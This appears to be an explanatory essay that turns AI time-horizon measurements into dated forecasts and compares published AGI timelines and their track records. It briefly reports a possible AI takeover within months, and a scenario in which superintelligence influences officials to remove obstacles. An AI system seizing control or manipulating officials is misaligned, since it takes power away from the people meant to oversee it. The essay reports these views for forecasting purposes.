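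Eager users can make a product popular, but they have less influence over work that involves many people or organizations, because a single cautious hospital department or insurer can delay everyone else. Even software companies have found that their customers need help. OpenAI sends engineers to work with clients such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, and directly with farmers, to adapt its models to jobs like advising on pesticides. This costs much less than rebuilding a factory, but it still takes people and time.

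AI could do some of this work itself, such as connecting old computer systems, training staff and preparing applications to regulators. Suppose a hospital needs one year to connect an agent to its records, one year to train its staff and two years for trials and approval. If AI cut the connection work to a month and halved the training time, the hospital would finish in two years and seven months instead of four years. Getting below two years would require shorter trials or faster approval.

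The essay *AI is not normal technology* agrees with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow adoption where safety matters, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both claims can be true, because a technology that spreads slowly can still change more than any before it.

The AI Futures Project disagrees most strongly about who needs to adopt AI. In its scenario, the important users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories already use new models for their own research, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or car makers to adopt them. The project expects this research to produce superintelligence, which could overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

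Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will help to build better AI, but they don't think this would remove the main limits, because those limits lie outside the technology. For example, an AI system can't make a drug trial finish early by improving its own code. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The history of electricity does little to settle this disagreement. Better dynamos made electricity cheaper, but they couldn't design the next dynamo or persuade a factory owner to replace his steam engine. If AI systems never learn to do such things well, past transitions are a good guide to how quickly they will spread. Otherwise, the comparison holds only for the parts of the process that still depend on people's consent or on waiting for results from the physical world.

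## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

To put a date on autonomy, a forecaster first has to decide what job an AI system must be able to do and how often it must succeed. The forecaster then picks a starting value and a range of doubling times, and adjusts for acceleration and for physical, economic and social limits. A useful forecast also includes probabilities and the results that would change them. The example throughout is a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year.

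### What counts as a month of work

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay by someone who works on METR's measure, compares a month-long task to the first project a new employee would do.

A month of office work can be much harder for AI than a month of programming. Wiblin describes AA-Briefcase, a test from mid-2026 that gives models a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files and colleagues who want different things. The leading model, Claude Fable, met every requirement of a task only about 3 percent of the time. That is far below 50 percent, though people might often miss a requirement too.

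Cotra questions whether a month is a natural unit of work. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she points out that a month-long project is easy to split among several people, while fixing one failing test is not. So agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some managing the others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

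Dividing a project into shorter tasks doesn't help unless something catches the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 42-hour tasks, and its user splits a 167-hour project into four such tasks. The chance that all four succeed is 1 in 16, about 6 percent, which is also what Ord's half-life rule gives for the undivided project. If a person or another agent checks each part, the first agent can redo the parts that failed, and the project becomes much more likely to succeed.

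One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this is nearly the same as the time one person would need. For longer projects, the time one person needs grows much faster than the time a team needs, so steady progress in team time would look superexponential on METR's chart.

### Dates from four starting values

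The calculation needs only the starting horizon and the doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(167 hours / starting horizon)

METR's 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 13.5 months. The table shows the same calculation for METR's 80% horizon and for the two rough estimates from OpenAI's real tasks.

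| Starting value | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50%: 16 hours in March 2026 | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| METR's tasks at 80%: 3.1 hours in March 2026 | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50%: 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 6.2 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 80%: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

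Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date in the first row by less than a year. Using the starting measure in the last row instead of the first delays it by two and a half years with four-month doubling, or four years with seven-month doubling. People who disagree about whether AI can do a month of work in 2027 or 2032 may therefore have different kinds of work in mind, even if they agree about the growth rate.

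A different starting value can move the date by a year, even with the same success rate and almost the same growth rate. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, assumed a doubling time of 125 days and calculated that the 80% horizon would reach one month in February 2029. The commenter started from a trend line that ended with Claude Opus 4.6, while the table starts from Mythos, which came out soon after.

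Naam notes that growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. But he doubts that performance on real work is doubling that fast, and the last two rows of the table assume that it is. The rates estimated earlier from OpenAI's data were 5 months per doubling at 50% and 19 months at 80%. At those rates, agents would reach a month of work in mid-2029 at 50% and in 2041 at 80%. Very little data supports either the 2041 date or the assumption that the 80% horizon will start doubling every four months.

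### Adjusting for acceleration and limits

The next table shows how two changes would affect the four-month column. In the first, the doubling time halves to two months in January 2027. In the second, a shortage of chips or power stops training compute from growing for two years from January 2028. During those two years, horizons double every 7.6 months, the doubling time estimated earlier for algorithms that improve sixfold a year.

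| Starting value | No change | Doubling time halves | Compute stops growing for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50% | Spring 2027 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| METR's tasks at 80% | Early 2028 | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50% | Late 2028 | Late 2027 | Summer 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 80% | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2030 |

Both changes matter more for later dates. Acceleration brings the first date forward by about two months and the last by 17 months. The shortage comes too late to affect the first date. It delays the last by less than a year because better algorithms keep progress going. If all progress stopped for those two years, the last date would move to late 2031.

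METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best reason to give acceleration some weight. Naam mentions a competing analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speed-up. They don't determine how much of the speed-up came from AI. If spending was the main cause, the pace will be harder to sustain, because budgets can't keep growing so quickly.

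Every date in the table is for capability. Approval procedures and laws that require human review could delay actual use by years.

### From dates to probabilities

A single date doesn't show how uncertain these inputs are. A simple remedy is to weight each doubling time by how likely it seems. The weights below are invented to show the method. The starting value is OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

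| Doubling time | Weight | AI can do a month of work | Chance of reaching it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 15% | Spring 2028 | 15% |
| 4 months | 35% | Late 2029 | 50% |
| 7 months | 30% | Early 2032 | 80% |
| 19 months | 20% | 2041 | 100% |

The median forecast is late 2029, with even chances that the actual date will be earlier or later. The average is in 2032 because the slow case is so much later. The curve might also flatten before it reaches the threshold, so the last figure should be below 100 percent.

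Confusing these summaries causes misunderstandings. After many readers took the title of the scenario *AI 2027* as a prediction, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily have less than a 50% chance of being right.

### What the published forecasts predict

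Most published forecasts concern something bigger than a month of work, and their definitions differ so much that their dates aren't directly comparable.

The AI Futures Project has used several milestones. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The project later switched to the "automated coder". According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A similar milestone for research is the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could reach either of the last two milestones without firing anybody, because people and AI could still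 do better together than either could alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defines AGI much more strictly, as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 percent than to 50.

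By July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted when "weakly general AI" would arrive, and about 1,900 had predicted when the "first general AI system" would. The first has to pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game. The second also has to assemble a model car, so its date depends partly on progress in robotics.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in late 2023.

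| Forecaster | Collected or published | Milestone | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
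| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The wording alone seems to have changed what researchers imagined. Small differences between surveys therefore don't mean much, but the gap between 2027 and 2050 is too large to come only from wording.

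Forecasts differ partly because their methods do. The AI Futures Project extends measured trends and models how AI speeds up research, while panels and surveys collect people's judgements, which may be based on trends, history or very little. Even forecasters who extend the same trend can disagree about how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It still said the pace suggested a median of about three years to AGI. The METR researcher's essay on extrapolation gives the end of 2028 as the median date for automating AI research, only a year after its faster trend reaches a month of work. The essay advises against extending the trend much further, because AI could speed up research and shortages could slow the growth of compute.

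Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction specific enough to test and argued that it probably wouldn't come true. Wiblin's forecasts are harder to score because he uses words instead of numbers. In January 2026 he said he would be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 but found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved these dates about a year earlier, considering 2027 "imaginable" and 2028 plausible, though he still saw a real chance that full automation would take until the mid-2030s.

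### The revisions after METR's assessment

Of the forecasts in the table, only the AI Futures Project's takes account of METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

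The forecasters estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, and used several methods to derive a date from that estimate and other data.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
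| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods rely on the same few months of Anthropic data. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, or if staff have exaggerated their gains, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

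The February date needs the most caution. The full model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and the project kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Less than three months before this forecast, even the most aggressive version of the model had given that speed-up under a 4 percent chance, so the remaining simulations were unusual. When the project also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. If the model failed because of something it leaves out, selecting its most extreme simulations won't correct for the omission. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

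Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in March, before METR's report, that timelines of one to four years fitted the existing trends. After the report, he predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were belatedly correcting their forecasts to account for what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, the sudden shift in opinion is a poor guide to the strength of METR's evidence.

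### How earlier forecasts have fared

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. That looked too low within weeks. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR can't say which forecast was closer, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Forecasters should therefore choose a measure that will still be reliable on the date they are forecasting.

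Cotra made a much larger error in an older model, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of that model by Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027. According to the review, she was close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, mainly on the basis of one paper about image recognition. The actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, improvement of 30 percent a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200 percent a year multiplies it by 243.

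Expert panels have also forecast test scores that were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but by less than the scores alone might suggest, since models do worse on real work than on benchmarks.

The AI 2027 scenario was too fast on the whole. The AI Futures Project judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and a later grading raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario has AI passing the human level in mid-2027, 26 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, AI would pass it in the summer of 2028, and at 75 percent, in early 2028.

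The overall grade combines very different results. Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was at 80 percent of the prediction and later passed it. By METR's figures, the boost to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Either this boost, which had lagged furthest behind, grew extremely quickly, or one of the two estimates of it was poor.

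A scenario's early accuracy is weak evidence for its later stages. *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to check. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had earned his reputation with a 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praises that forecast as nearly all correct. But it predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years later than it did, and it predicted a flood of AI propaganda that didn't appear.

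Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models would score on tests, and to expect those scores to change real work sooner than they did. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's data fits that pattern, because AI 2027 predicted that agents would by now be doing tasks that take several months. Revenue is an exception, because it has grown faster than almost anyone expected.

Many forecasters also react too strongly to the latest news. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than the project had in April. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his automated-coder median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the project settled on 2027 for the harder research milestone.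 Early in 2026, Wiblin published an explanation of why experts' timelines were lengthening, just as they began to shorten again. He says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

### Results that would change the forecast

Saying in advance which results would be decisive makes it harder to overreact. In the example with four doubling times, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks would have the following values in June 2027, eight months after the starting value.

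| Doubling time | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months | 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in June 2027 | 4 h 16 min | 64 min | 35 min | 21 min |

The readings are useful only if OpenAI keeps publishing and doesn't change its method. Even then, a small error in the share of impossible requests can halve or double the estimated horizon, so a reading of 35 minutes would do little to rule out a doubling time of four months.

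To revise the forecast, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well its doubling time predicted the result, then rescales the weights to total 100 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, a reading of 35 minutes would lower the chance of reaching a month of work by late 2029 from 50 percent to about 35 percent. A reading of 4 hours 16 minutes would raise the chance of reaching it by spring 2028 from 15 percent to about 74 percent.

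Other evidence could change the weights sooner. The two-month case would deserve more weight if METR found a similar doubling of progress at OpenAI or Google, and less if Anthropic's next few models fell back to the company's old pace. A long halt to training or a severe chip shortage would delay all four dates, but a forecaster should adjust for these separately because neither is evidence of how well agents do the work.
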